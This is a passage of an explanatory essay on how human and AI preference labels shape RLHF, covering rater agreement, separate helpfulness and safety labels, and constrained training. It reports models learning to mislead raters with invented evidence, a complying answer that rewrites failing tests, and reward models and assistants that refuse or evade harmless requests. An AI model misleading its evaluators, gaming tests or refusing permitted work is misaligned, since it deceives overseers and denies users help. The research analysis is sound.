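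The halo effect is another possible explanation. Raters may form one opinion of an answer and base both scores on it, as the psychiatrists in the mental health study seem to have done with the likelihood and severity of harm. The weak correlations for complexity and verbosity don't count against this, because neither end of those scales is better, so a favourable impression wouldn't push the score in either direction. The correlation of only 0.50 for coherence might count against it, since higher coherence is better, but most answers scored too close to the maximum for the scores to vary much.

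The published agreement figures allow a rough check on how much the raters themselves contributed. If two raters agree at level r, the average of n raters has a reliability of

reliability = n × r / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

In HelpSteer2, kappa after filtering was 0.79 for both helpfulness and correctness. If we treat kappa as the reliability of a single rater, the average of three raters has a reliability of 2.37/2.58, or about 0.92. If separate panels of three had scored helpfulness and correctness, random differences between the panels would have limited the correlation to about 0.92, even if both words meant exactly the same thing. The actual correlation was 0.943, so some of it seems to come from having the same people give both scores. This need not be a halo effect, because a rater who believes an answer's steps are correct will score it high on both scales.

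The wording of the guidelines suggests the third explanation, that they partly define one quality in terms of the other. Both sets require a correct answer to cover everything in the instruction, and the HelpSteer2 version names the scale "Correctness/Completeness". An irrelevant answer gets 0 for correctness, even if every sentence in it is true. In one worked example from the first set, the prompt asks for a two-sentence summary of a passage about blue light. A reply that only copies the passage's first sentence, which is true, gets 1 for correctness and 0 for helpfulness.

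By the same rule, a rater could give answer C a 0 for correctness, because it suggests a locksmith and doesn't attempt the task. The true but useless remark about spring-loaded pins would also score badly. Scores on the two scales can still differ. In another worked example, which asks whether a paragraph contains religious comments, the reply "No" gets 4 for both correctness and helpfulness, while a full sentence with the same content gets 4 for correctness and 3 for helpfulness.

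The documented overlap in the definitions must explain some of the correlation, but how much is unclear. HelpSteer2's raters also ticked boxes for incorrect, irrelevant and missing information, which would help separate truth from completeness, but the released labels include only the five scores. New experiments could separate the explanations by changing one part of the study at a time.

| Explanation | Test | Result that would support it |
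|---|---|---|
| Correctness drives usefulness | Change one fact in a good answer, then have people act on either version | People with the false version succeed less often |
| One impression affects both scores | Change only the tone of an answer | Correctness scores change although the facts don't |
| The definitions overlap | Score false statements and missing information separately | The score for false statements alone correlates much less with helpfulness |

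All three could be true. It would also help to have different people score each quality, as Hosking and colleagues did. But a fall from 0.94 to 0.92 would mean little, because separate panels could hardly produce a higher figure.

### Training models to convince

If raters can't tell correct answers from convincing ones, training on their judgements could reward a model for being convincing. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this by comparing two models before and after such training. One answered questions about long passages by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice, and the other wrote computer programs. Both had about 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

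The researchers trained the first model in two ways, once with a reward model trained on people's judgements of such arguments and once with one trained on public votes on Chatbot Arena. There weren't enough human judgements of programs to train a reward model. A pilot study had found that people checked each program with 2.4 simple tests on average, so the researchers rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests for the problem. This imitated raters well, since their verdicts correlated at 0.59 with the two easy tests but only 0.49 with whether the program was correct.

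The evaluation used 250 questions per task, all with known correct answers. Thirty-five people recruited online judged the answers to questions, with three minutes for each. Ten engineering and computer science students judged the programs, with ten minutes for each. The judges earned more for correct verdicts.

| Task and training signal | Change in approval | Raters' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers that raters approved, before and after |
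|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programs, two easy tests | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | Up 18.3 points |

The models' real accuracy hardly improved. With the first training signal, raters were wrong more than half the time. The trained model supported wrong answers with invented or selective evidence from the passage. The programs became harder to read and had fewer of the mistakes people usually look for, but they still failed the harder tests.

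These raters had three minutes to read passages that averaged about 5,000 tokens, or several thousand words. That was too little time to read carefully, so they mostly had to judge the argument. Even before the training, they approved more than 40% of the wrong answers.

While trying to build on this work, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found serious flaws in the training code that might explain much of the effect (*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*). The code cut each passage to 482 tokens, so the model usually had too little text to determine the right answer. The reward models didn't receive the passage. In the rerun, the trained model gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time and argued for it.

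Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with Chatbot Arena votes but gave both models the full passage. They also used a language model that could read longer texts and had it reason before answering. This time its accuracy rose with the reward. When they cut the passages again, accuracy was much lower but no longer fell as the reward rose, so the new model or the reasoning step must also have made some difference.

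The replication covered one of the three settings and included no human raters, so it doesn't show whether people would still approve more wrong answers. In the programming task, the code cut off about 30% of the problem descriptions, but the critics would be somewhat surprised if such flaws explained most of that result. Wen and colleagues replied that many developers also shorten texts to save computing power. They wrote that they had withheld the passage from the reward model trained on judgements of arguments because real raters have no time to check long documents.

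The critics are right that this is a poor model of standard training, in which the language model can normally read the text it is answering questions about. But the original result still describes what can happen when neither the model nor its judge has access to the facts. The model can't earn a reward through accuracy, so it learns to sound correct instead. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and dispute only how strongly standard training brings it out.

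### More wins and fewer good answers

In *HRLAIF*, a Tencent study, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2024) found a similar split between two human measures. They trained a model with 13 billion parameters on preferences from GPT-3.5 instead of human raters. About 20 people then judged its answers to 240 Chinese prompts without knowing which model had written them. These raters picked the better of two answers and marked each answer as satisfactory or not. A satisfactory answer had to be honest and harmless and help effectively.

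| Model | Satisfactory answers | Win rate against the starting model |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 62.9% | 50% |
| Early in training | 62.5% | 51.5% |
| Middle of training | 58.3% | 58.1% |
| Late in training | 54.6% | 54.4% |

By the middle of training, people preferred the new model although fewer of its answers were satisfactory than the old model's. This can happen because an answer preferred for its style counts as a full win. Suppose the old model answers six of ten prompts well. The new model writes fuller answers and wins six of the ten comparisons, but it also adds an error to one answer that used to be good, so it has a 60% win rate but answers only five prompts well. Li and colleagues read through cases and found that the wins came mainly from more detailed versions of answers that were already satisfactory, while the extra detail introduced false statements and faulty reasoning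 elsewhere.

The fall from 62.9% to 58.3% is only 11 answers out of 240, and Li and colleagues report no test of whether it could be chance. The further fall late in training makes chance less likely, as does a drop from 47.3 to 39.4 in the model's average on four standard tests of ability. The experiment shows that people can prefer a model in direct comparisons while rejecting more of its answers one by one, so a developer who recorded only win rates would have missed the decline. Because the labels came from GPT-3.5, it doesn't show that training on human preferences would have had the same effect.

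### Giving judges the facts

Li and colleagues traced the problem to labels that ignored correctness. When GPT-3.5 chose between two answers to a mathematics problem, it agreed with human checkers only 56% of the time, and 48% for multiple-choice questions. They therefore gave it the standard answers and changed the procedure:

1. GPT-3.5 extracts the final result of each answer and compares it with the standard one.
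2. Every correct answer beats every wrong one, whatever its style.
3. GPT-3.5 compares the reasoning of the correct answers. Pairs of wrong answers don't count.

Agreement rose to 80% for mathematics and 82% for multiple-choice questions, and the cost per prompt rose only from ¥0.32 to ¥0.35. Human labels for the same nine answers would have cost about ¥150. A model trained with the new labels gave satisfactory answers 65.0% of the time and still won 56.9% of comparisons with the starting model.

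This is encouraging, but the gain over the starting model is only five answers. Two of those were answers to safety prompts, for which the researchers had added separate training data. Multiple-choice questions improved from 12 satisfactory answers out of 20 to 15, while mathematics stayed at 5 out of 20 despite the better labels. The method also needs questions with a known answer. Li and colleagues suggest that automatic tests could take the place of known answers for programs, but Wen and colleagues' results show that the tests would have to be harder than the ones raters write themselves.

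For open questions, raters have to check the facts, and telling them to do so isn't enough. Hosking and colleagues' raters could look everything up and still missed most factual errors. The students who judged programs for Wen and colleagues could run them and write their own tests. In both studies the raters had the means to check but little time. A developer could pay for each checked claim instead of each pair of answers, or have one person verify the facts and pass the results to another who gives the score. The second arrangement would also stop an early impression of the answer from influencing the fact check.

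Hiring experts is another option, though the psychiatrists' disagreements showed its limits. For HelpSteer2, NVIDIA took the cheaper precaution of removing prompts that required code, because the raters had no programming expertise. For the remaining prompts, raters could tick a box if they couldn't verify the key information in an answer. A developer could send those answers to a specialist, but raters will only tick the box if they already have doubts, and confident wording makes doubts less likely.

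An AI model could also write a critique that points to possible errors, so that the rater only has to check those passages. This would save time, but the rater might trust the critique for the same reasons they trust the answer. Hosking and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Si and colleagues, which found that people relied too much on a model's explanations when these were convincing but wrong. Models writing critiques today would make far fewer mistakes in mathematics than GPT-3.5 did, but their remaining mistakes would be hard to spot on questions without a standard answer. A fair trial would therefore include some false critiques, and count both the errors raters catch and the good answers they reject because of a false critique.

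## Helpfulness and safety as separate labels

Scores for usefulness and correctness tend to rise and fall together because false answers are usually useless, but usefulness and safety often conflict. For example, working instructions for opening a neighbour's door are useful to the asker because they make a break-in possible. A rater who gives such an answer a single overall rating has to weigh usefulness against safety, and the rating doesn't show how they did so. Some developers therefore ask raters to judge helpfulness and, separately, to give a safety label that records whether the answer could cause harm.

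### Different conversations for each label

Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) collected helpfulness and harmlessness preferences in separate conversations for *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Raters chatted with a model and saw two possible replies at each turn. In the helpfulness task, they asked for help, for example with editing a document, and picked the more helpful and honest reply. In the harmlessness task, they tried to provoke bad behaviour, such as help with a bank robbery, and picked the more harmful reply. For training, the researchers then treated the less harmful reply as the preferred one.

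The researchers left both terms mostly undefined, hoping that variety and the combined judgement of many raters would make up for the lack of rules. When they later checked a sample, they agreed with the raters' choices only about 63% of the time.

For Llama 2 in 2023, raters again mostly applied Meta's separate helpfulness and safety guidelines to different prompts. In the safety batches, they also recorded whether both answers were safe, only the preferred one was, or neither was.

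Both projects separated the labels by prompt, which means that the label and the topic arrive together. The Anthropic data show how far this goes. Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, audited them and found only one topic that the two parts shared, the small talk between rater and model. The helpful part was about cooking, history and holidays, and the harmless part about matters such as digital piracy and alcohol. The result is a dataset with two nearly empty cells:

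| | Raters judged helpfulness | Raters judged harm |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary request | Yes | Rarely |
| Dangerous request | Rarely | Yes |

A reward model trained on both the helpful and harmless parts of the data can predict most choices from the topic of the prompt. It can favour detail in answers about recipes and refusal in answers about crime, without learning what makes an answer harmful. Other features of the prompt can be similar shortcuts. The words "Muslim" and "Jewish" were more frequent in the harmless part, and "American" and "old" in the helpful part. When Chehbouni and colleagues trained small language models on the data, the models became overcautious to different degrees about different demographic groups.

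Suppose the lock question did appear in both parts. A rater in the helpfulness task prefers A, the working steps, to C, the refusal that suggests a locksmith. A rater in the harmlessness task also picks A, but as the more harmful reply, so C is recorded as the winner. The combined data then contain both rankings of the same two replies. According to the audit, about 73% of the data come from the helpfulness task. If the lock question appeared in the same proportion, a Bradley-Terry reward model would score A higher than C by ln(0.73/0.27), or about 1.0. That gap depends on how many conversations of each kind Anthropic collected, not on whether the help is worth the risk.

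The two parts differ in more than topic. Raters continued each conversation from the reply they had picked, so the red-team conversations (those meant to provoke the model) got steadily worse while the helpful ones improved. Bai and colleagues think this made it harder to train a model that was both helpful and harmless, and they advise others to have raters pick the better reply in both tasks. The two parts also drew on different mixes of models. The first batch had 44,000 helpfulness comparisons and 42,000 harmlessness ones. Later batches, with replies from improved models, added 74,000 helpfulness comparisons but only 2,000 harmlessness ones. A reward model could therefore also learn to treat the style of an early model as a sign of harmlessness.

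### Both questions about the same answer

If raters judge the same responses for both helpfulness and safety, the label is no longer confounded with the topic. When they rank response A first for helpfulness and response C first for safety, the prompt can't explain the difference, because both responses answer the same prompt.

Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *BeaverTails*, built a large dataset this way at Peking University. They took most of their prompts from Anthropic's red-team conversations and had Alpaca-7B, a small chat model, write several answers to each. More than 70 full-time raters then worked in two stages:

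1. The rater reads a question together with one answer and checks the pair against 14 categories of harm, among them violence, theft, privacy violation, self-harm and misinformation about law or safety.
2. If the pair poses no risk in any category, it gets the verdict "safe". One risky category is enough for "unsafe".
3. In the second stage, the rater sees one prompt with several answers, each already marked with its verdict, and ranks them by helpfulness.
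4. The rater ranks the same answers again by harmlessness. Every safe answer has to come before every unsafe one. A rater who thinks a verdict is wrong can flag it, and the researchers check it.

The safety verdict applies to the question and answer as a pair. A racist question answered with "I agree!" is unsafe, but the same question answered with a rebuttal can be safe. Filters that score the toxicity of each text separately would reject the question before any model could answer it well.

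Ji and colleagues arrived at a two-stage rating process by trial and error. For the first two weeks, raters judged safety and ranked the answers in a single step, and they disagreed so much that a large part of the rankings was unusable. They disagreed about whether a wrong answer could count as harmless, and about topics such as gun control. Splitting the question of harm into 14 narrower questions raised agreement in quality checks by about 15%.

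In the finished dataset of 333,963 labelled question-answer pairs, raters agreed on 81.68% of safety verdicts, 62.39% of helpfulness comparisons and 60.91% of harmlessness comparisons. Agreement on safety is still much higher after correcting for chance. Raters called 55% of the pairs unsafe, so two people guessing at that rate would agree 51% of the time, which gives a kappa of about 0.63. Chance agreement on the comparisons is about 50%, which gives a kappa of only 0.25 for helpfulness and 0.22 for harmlessness.

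The harmlessness figure is surprisingly low, given that the rules decide part of it in advance. If one answer is safe and the other unsafe, everyone who accepts those verdicts must rank the pair the same way. If such pairs made up 22% of the data and raters always agreed on them, they would have agreed on only half of the remaining pairs, no more than expected by chance. The raters may also have disagreed about the verdicts, but they seem to have told safe from unsafe fairly well and agreed little on which of two safe answers was safer.

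Nearly all the prompts in the same-answer dataset came from attempts to provoke a model, so it has both labels for dangerous requests but few of either kind for ordinary ones. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023), a sister project that trained models on labels of this kind, added prompts unrelated to safety.

### What the raters were told to ignore

Separate rankings help only if raters leave safety out of the helpfulness ranking. The appendix to *Safe RLHF* describes helpfulness as distinct from harmlessness and refers readers to the BeaverTails guidelines. Under those guidelines, raters should exclude both safety and correctness from the helpfulness ranking and consider only whether the answer gives the questioner what they want. Law and morality don't matter in this ranking ("what is important is to get the job done!"), so if someone asks for a crime plan, the more detailed and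 workable plan is the more helpful one.

Applied to the lock on a neighbour's front door, these rules would probably give the following result:

| Answer | Verdict | Helpfulness rank | Harmlessness rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: working steps | Unsafe | 1 or 2 | 3 or 4 |
| B: confident steps that fail | Unsafe | 1 or 2 | 3 or 4 |
| C: declines, suggests a locksmith | Safe | 3 | 1 |
| D: does not know | Safe | 4 | 2 |

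The two rankings clearly separate A from C, which a single verdict can't do, but neither separates A from B. Raters have to ignore whether the steps work, and if two answers seem equally helpful, the guidelines favour the more persuasive, specific and credible one, so B could rank above A. "Helpfulness" in BeaverTails is therefore closer to compliance, doing what the request literally asks, than to usefulness, and training on it rewards a model for sounding convincing.

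The harmlessness ranking also mixes safety with usefulness and correctness. The guidelines rank a safe answer with advice, facts and legal background above a bare refusal, even though the refusal is no more harmful, which is why C beats D in the table. Rewarding the fuller answer may be sensible, but it makes the safety label depend partly on usefulness. The misinformation category makes it depend partly on correctness too. A false answer about a historical event counts as safe, but the false claim that eating 4,000 mg of salt is fine counts as unsafe because someone might act on it.

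These overlaps arise partly because the question is unusual. In early talks with the company that supplied their raters, Dai and colleagues found that people could struggle with "artificially decoupled" preferences. They wrote guides with many examples, and of about 200 candidates they kept the 70 who matched the researchers' answers at least 90% of the time. This is Coyne's extension model, which suits a definition that few people would come up with themselves.

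### Putting the labels back together

Two labels don't train a model by themselves. When the model has to choose between A and C, something has to settle how much helpfulness a given amount of risk is worth. Dai and colleagues train two models on the rankings, a reward model R for helpfulness and a cost model C for harm. The reward model uses the Bradley-Terry formula. So does the cost model, with an addition that gives its score a meaningful zero. For each answer, it also has to predict the safety verdict:

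P(unsafe) = 1 / (1 + exp(−C))

Unlike ordinary rewards, costs have a fixed point at 0, the border between safe and unsafe. A cost of 1 means a 73% chance that raters would call the answer unsafe, and a cost of −1 means a 27% chance.

**A weighted sum** is the simplest way to combine the two:

score = R − ν × C

Suppose the prompt doesn't say who owns the lock, and the models give A a reward of 2.0 and a cost of 1.0, and C a reward of 0.5 and a cost of −1.0.

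| Weight on cost | Score of A | Score of C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| ν = 0.5 | 2.0 − 0.5 = 1.5 | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0 | A |
| ν = 1 | 2.0 − 1.0 = 1.0 | 0.5 + 1.0 = 1.5 | C |

The choice flips at ν = 0.75. The two rows have the same answers and raters and differ only in ν, which the developer picked.

**A strict order** puts one quality first and uses the other only to break ties or to choose among the remaining answers. If unsafe answers are ruled out, A loses to C however useful A is. InstructGPT's final evaluations came close to this, with an exception for much more helpful answers. Llama 2 used a similar rule in training. Only the safety score counted if the prompt was flagged as risky or the answer scored below a safety threshold, and only the helpfulness score counted otherwise. A strict order avoids having to decide how much helpfulness makes up for a given harm, but its results depend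 heavily on where the line between safe and unsafe is drawn. An answer with a cost of 0.1 loses to a useless one with a cost of −0.1, although raters could easily have judged both the same way.

**A constraint** is what gives *Safe RLHF* its name. The aim is to make the average reward as high as possible while the average cost stays under a limit:

maximise J_R = average of R, subject to J_C = (average of C) + d ≤ 0

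A higher d makes the limit stricter. When d is 0, the average cost can be at most 0, and when d is 3, it can be at most −3. Dai and colleagues would have preferred to require a cost of 0 or less for every answer, but training can't guarantee that, so they limited the average instead.

To solve the problem they use a method named after the mathematician Lagrange, which turns the limit into a price λ:

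min over the model, max over λ ≥ 0, of [−J_R + λ × J_C]

Training alternates between two steps. The program first adjusts the language model to raise reward minus λ times cost, just as with a weighted sum. It then adjusts λ itself:

ln λ (new) = ln λ (old) + α × λ (old) × J_C

If the average cost is above the limit, J_C is positive and λ, the weight on harm, rises. If the average cost is below the limit, λ falls and helpfulness counts for more. In the first round, λ started at 1 and α was 0.01, so an average cost 2 points over the limit would have raised λ to about 1.02 in one step.

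In the lock example, suppose the model gives answer A with probability p and C otherwise, with the same scores as above. The average reward is 0.5 + 1.5p and the average cost is 2p − 1. If the limit d is 0, the highest reward allowed is at p = 0.5, where the average cost reaches the limit. At λ = 0.75, the same weight at which A and C tied, changing p has no effect on reward minus λ times cost, so training has no incentive to move p away from 0.5. The developer therefore chooses the limit, and training finds the weight that goes with it.

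The example also shows a weakness of limiting an average. The model meets the limit but still gives out lock-picking steps half of the time, because safe answers offset unsafe ones. Setting d to 0.5 makes the limit stricter and lowers the highest allowed p to 0.25. Dai and colleagues set d to 0 in the first round and to 3 in the next two. Choosing d therefore still requires some human judgement about acceptable risk, which replaces the judgement about ν.

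Dai and colleagues compared the constraint with seven fixed weights from 0.01 to 100. Very low and very high weights improved one quality at the expense of the other, and GPT-4 judged even the moderate weights of 1 and 2 to be worse than the constraint. After three rounds, raters found 2.45% of the model's answers harmful, down from 53.08% for the starting model. Human raters also preferred the final model on both qualities, with scores that correspond to winning about 89% of the time on helpfulness and 80% on harmlessness. The starting model was a weak 2023 model with hardly any safety training, so it had a lot of room to improve. From the second round on, the researchers also added prompts that the previous model had failed on, which would have helped any method.

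### Dual and single preferences

Dai and colleagues collected both overall preferences and separate judgements of helpfulness and safety for the answers from their first round. Raters agreed with one another 61.65% of the time on overall preference, 69.00% on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety. In spot checks, the researchers accepted fewer than 80% of the overall judgements and at least 90% of the separate ones. This is fairly good evidence that the separate questions are easier to answer consistently, though the rule that safe answers outrank unsafe ones may account for some of the agreement on safety.

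It is harder to say whether separate labels also produce better models. Besides the BeaverTails experiment, *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2025) reports a comparison on a newer dataset, with 166,800 preferences, 19 categories of harm and three levels of severity. The dataset contains both "dual" preferences, which are separate judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness, and "single" preferences, which combine all considerations in a single overall choice. The table gives the share of comparisons that each trained model won against its own starting model.

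| Starting model | Single: helpfulness, harmlessness | Dual: helpfulness, harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B, BeaverTails | 65.1%, 68.6% | 85.6%, 82.6% |
| Alpaca 1, PKU-SafeRLHF | 81.4%, 86.1% | 87.3%, 86.5% |
| Alpaca 2, PKU-SafeRLHF | 84.3%, 88.6% | 87.4%, 94.0% |
| Alpaca 3, PKU-SafeRLHF | 82.5%, 86.8% | 87.8%, 92.5% |

Models trained on dual preferences won every comparison, by 0.4 to 20 points. But the models in the right-hand column were also trained differently, using the constraint with its adjustable penalty, while the single-preference models used ordinary RLHF, which has no separate safety score to constrain. *Safe RLHF* reports that separate labels did worse with a fixed weight than with the constraint, which suggests that the training method matters. A fair comparison would train one model on single preferences and another on a weighted sum of separate labels, using the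 same algorithm for both and the best weight for the sum. The gap would probably be smaller than the one in the table.

One result in BeaverTails holds the method fixed. When Ji and colleagues replaced the cost model with 14 classifiers, one for each category of harm, and used the highest of their probabilities as the cost, the harmlessness win rate fell from 82.6% to 64.5%. When they used the average instead, it fell to 59.1%. An answer that is slightly harmful in three categories isn't necessarily worse than one that is severely harmful in one, and the harmlessness ranking seems to contain information about severity that the categories lack.

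PKU-SafeRLHF also shows that the labels are hard to keep separate in practice. In an example in the appendix, someone asks how to bribe an official without leaving evidence. Answer A explains how to use an intermediary, and answer B warns that bribery is illegal and suggests a lawyer. Under the BeaverTails rule about crime plans, A should win on helpfulness, but B received both the helpfulness and harmlessness labels. In the paper's diagram of the procedure, by contrast, an answer that agrees to help with poison gets the helpfulness label and a refusal gets the safety label.

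There are at least two possible reasons. The newer guidelines put accuracy first, and a rater might doubt that the bribery plan would work. Raters also see GPT-4's safety verdict and a short critique of each answer before they choose, and a critique that calls answer A unethical may well affect the helpfulness ranking. Ji and colleagues say the AI assistance made the labels more consistent, but higher agreement is weak evidence of better labels, as it is when raters ask a chatbot. We can't tell from one case how often the two labels merge, but anyone with the dataset could count how often the unsafe answer is ranked more helpful when the prompt asks for something criminal.

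### What "harmless" turned out to mean

The Anthropic data are the most widely used, and the most is known about what models learn from them. Bai and colleagues report that reward models trained on either the helpfulness or the harmlessness comparisons performed "much worse than chance" on the other set. If helpfulness and harmlessness were unrelated, a model trained on one would get about half of the comparisons on the other right by chance. A score far below half means the model has learned something close to the opposite preference.

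Some of this disagreement is appropriate. When someone asks how to rob a bank, the more helpful reply is usually the more harmful one, so even perfect labels would disagree. The disagreement becomes a problem if the models have learned a cruder rule, such as scoring replies by whether they engage with the request, with one model rewarding engagement and the other penalising it. A reward model trained on both parts of the data together did learn to favour help in ordinary conversations and polite refusals in dangerous ones, and larger models did this better than small ones.

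The audit gives a reason to suspect the cruder rule. Chehbouni and colleagues sampled a tenth of the 42,000 red-team comparisons from the first batch and read the replies that counted as the harmless choice:

| Category | What the reply does | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | Declines for safety reasons, or explains the harm and gives advice | 11.8% |
| Unhelpful | Fails to perform: nonsense, repeating the question, not understanding | 44.5% |
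| Harmful | Answers the dangerous request or insults a group, but less badly than the alternative | 43.7% |

Only about one in eight winning replies is what most people would call harmless. The largest group won because the model failed, so a lack of capability was recorded as good alignment behaviour. For example, a row of punctuation marks in reply to the question about the neighbour's door is safe only because it contains no answer. Another large group was harmful outright and won only because the other reply was worse. The raters were not at fault, since they had to choose between two replies and could not mark both as bad. The safe-or-unsafe verdicts in BeaverTails and the extra label for Llama 2 both allow this. The researchers devised the categories and did the labelling themselves, but the proportions are too lopsided for a few doubtful cases to matter.

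Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, a study from June 2026, examined what reward models make of such data. They trained 54 of them, from six small language models of the GPT-2 and SmolLM2 families. Each was trained on the helpful part, the harmless part or both, three times over with different random starting points. The researchers then tested how often the reward models favoured the better answer on standard benchmarks. Four of the tests of helpfulness show the pattern:

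| Test | Trained on helpful part | Trained on harmless part | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval, easy | 87.4% | 17.8% | 88.4% |
| MT Bench, easy | 79.2% | 36.3% | 72.0% |
| LLMBar, neighbouring instruction | 23.5% | 74.3% | 21.4% |
| LLMBar, manual | 20.7% | 65.5% | 20.9% |

The first two tests contain ordinary requests, and the LLMBar tests contain pairs in which the worse answer looks better. Tanwar and Atanasova conclude that training for harmlessness makes a reward model more robust against deceptive answers. But the harmlessness models could also simply favour the less impressive of two answers, which would make them fail the ordinary tests and pass the deceptive ones, as they did. They could have learned this preference from the "harmless" winners, nearly half of which were failed replies in the audit's sample.

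The safety tests support the same conclusion. The harmlessness models made the right choice 98.7% of the time when a request should have been refused, but only 5.8% of the time when it merely sounded dangerous and should have been answered. They seem to have learned to favour refusals largely regardless of whether the request was harmful.

To measure how much a model trained on both parts keeps of what the specialised ones learned, the researchers define

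retention = (cases that the mixed model and at least one specialised model get right) / (cases that at least one specialised model gets right)

Average retention was 0.567 on helpfulness tests and 0.623 on harmlessness tests. The researchers interpret this as interference between the two goals. However, retention is a harsh measure of the mixed model when the specialised models have opposite habits. If one always favours the longer answer and the other always favours the shorter one, at least one of them is right every time, so the mixed model would need a perfect score to reach a retention of 1. On most of the helpfulness tests, the mixed models did about as well as those trained on the helpful part alone. They mainly lost the harmlessness models' success on the deceptive pairs, which may not have been worth keeping.

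Tanwar and Atanasova also studied the models' individual units, called neurons. Switching off the neurons that were most active on harmlessness data lowered the harmlessness models' accuracy on safety tests by 12 points on average and slightly raised it on helpfulness tests. Nearly half of the neurons linked to one goal were also linked to the other. When the researchers copied the activity of these shared neurons into a mixed model, its judgements moved in opposite directions depending on whether the activity came from a helpfulness model or a harmlessness model. This is more direct evidence of a conflict than the retention scores, because it shows that the same neurons can have opposing effects.

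The experiment doesn't show whether the conflict comes from the goals themselves, the separation by topic, or a "harmless" label that often meant "failed". The models are very small by current standards, and Bai and colleagues had already found that larger models handle mixed data better. Repeating the experiment with BeaverTails, where both labels describe the same answers, would remove the difference in topic. If the shared neurons still showed the conflict, the goals would be the more likely cause.

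### The case for one overall judgement

A serious argument against splitting the labels is that the user receives only one answer. If someone is locked out of a shed, and A ranks first on one label and C on the other, the rankings don't settle which answer the model should send. A person who judges the whole case can consider details that no formula contains, for example that the prompt mentions a lawnmower, which makes a burglary less likely, or that the asker has small children waiting outside. A fixed weight treats a given harm score the same in every conversation, and a constraint on the average doesn't apply to individual cases. Separate labels can also require raters to rank crime plans by how workable they are, and raters may know less about that than about what a decent assistant should do.

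An overall judgement doesn't show how each rater weighed helpfulness against safety, so if the developer later decides that the model is too cautious, they can't use the data to correct only that. With separate labels, the developer can lower ν or loosen the limit. They can also work out an overall choice from the separate scores and a weight, but nobody can recover the separate scores from the choice.

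The two kinds of judgement can also be used together, and the single and dual preferences in PKU-SafeRLHF would allow this. Suppose 60% of raters prefer A to C overall. With the rewards and costs from the lock example, the scores of A and C differ by 1.5 − 2ν. The Bradley-Terry formula requires this difference to be ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, so the raters' implied weight ν is about 0.55. Fitting the weight over many prompts would show how much risk people accept in exchange for help. If it were much higher for questions about medicine than about locks, that would support the objection that one fixed weight isn't enough, and the developer could use different weights for different subjects. Overall judgements are a good source for the weight if the raters are the people who should decide it, so seventy raters hired because they agree with the researchers are a poor choice, even if they rank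 the answers well.

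## Helpfulness, compliance and refusal

A rater who gives an overall judgement of an answer has to decide whether the model should have done what the user asked. Compliance, or doing what a request literally asks, is usually helpful. For example, someone who asks for a soup recipe usually wants one. A rater who rewarded only compliance would therefore give nearly the same scores as one who rewarded helpfulness. They would disagree about a minority of requests, including most of those where the model has to choose between helping and declining.

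### Three hard requests

| Request | An answer that complies | A better answer |
|---|---|---|
| "Which antibiotic should I take for the flu?" | Names a drug and a dose | Explains that a virus causes flu and antibiotics don't work on viruses |
| "Make the failing tests in my program pass." | Rewrites the tests so that they accept the wrong results | Repairs the program |
| "Can you help me hack into my neighbor's wifi?" | Gives steps | Declines and suggests asking the neighbour for a guest password |

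The first request rests on a false belief. A rater who shares the belief will see the drug and dose as what the user wanted and the correction as a failure to answer. InstructGPT's guidelines told raters to reward answers that reject false premises, but such guidelines help only if the rater recognises that the premise is false.

In the second case, following the request literally defeats its purpose. The user wants a working program, and the tests are only a way of checking that it works. A rater who runs the tests will see them all pass, and has to read the changes to find out why.

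The third request is harmful. Complying may serve the asker very well, and the reason to decline is the harm to the neighbour. A rater who marks down the complying answer in all three rows is therefore judging helpfulness in the first two and safety in the third. The wifi request comes from *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), where a model recommends an app called VeryEasyHack. The advice is made up, so the model complied in form but gave the asker nothing useful.

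Safety is only one reason for a model not to comply with a request. *Broadening the scope of noncompliance*, a post from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), argues that models should also handle several other kinds of request with caution.

### Four ways of not complying

An answer that doesn't comply can take several forms, shown here with invented replies to the wifi request.

| Kind | Example |
|---|---|
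| Refusal for lack of ability | "I can't help, because I don't know how wifi security works." |
| Refusal for safety | "I won't help, because this would be unauthorised access." |
| Evasive answer | "Wifi is a fascinating technology! What else is on your mind?" |
| Partial help | "Intruders mostly exploit weak passwords. If your own connection is down, your neighbour may have a guest network." |

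Both refusals make it clear that the model is declining. An evasive answer provides no help but doesn't make that clear, so the user may not realise that asking again is pointless. Partial help gives some of what the user wanted and leaves out the dangerous part.

These categories describe an answer's wording, not its cause, which can't be determined from a single answer. The refusal studies described below also sort answers by wording.

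### When raters reward evasion

Anthropic's first assistant trained to be both helpful and harmless often refused to answer controversial questions. After a user asked something objectionable, it could stay evasive for the rest of the conversation. Bai and colleagues attribute this to crowdworkers rewarding evasive replies to harmful requests. The crowdworkers were likely to do so because their task was to pick the more harmful of two replies, and a reply with no content is rarely the more harmful one.

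*Constitutional AI* set out to train an assistant that never evades. It should still decline harmful requests but always engage with the user and explain its objection. The method replaces human harmlessness labels with a short list of written principles, the "constitution":

1. A helpful-only model answers a prompt designed to provoke harmful behaviour.
2. The researchers instruct the model to point out what is harmful in its answer, and then to rewrite the answer accordingly. They can repeat this with other principles.
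3. They fine-tune the model on the rewritten answers.
4. The fine-tuned model writes two answers to each harmful prompt, and an AI model picks the one that fits a principle better.
5. The researchers mix these choices with human judgements of helpfulness, train a reward model on the mixture, and use it to train the assistant.

Crowdworkers compared the resulting models with models trained on human harmlessness labels. They judged the new models less harmful at a given level of helpfulness.

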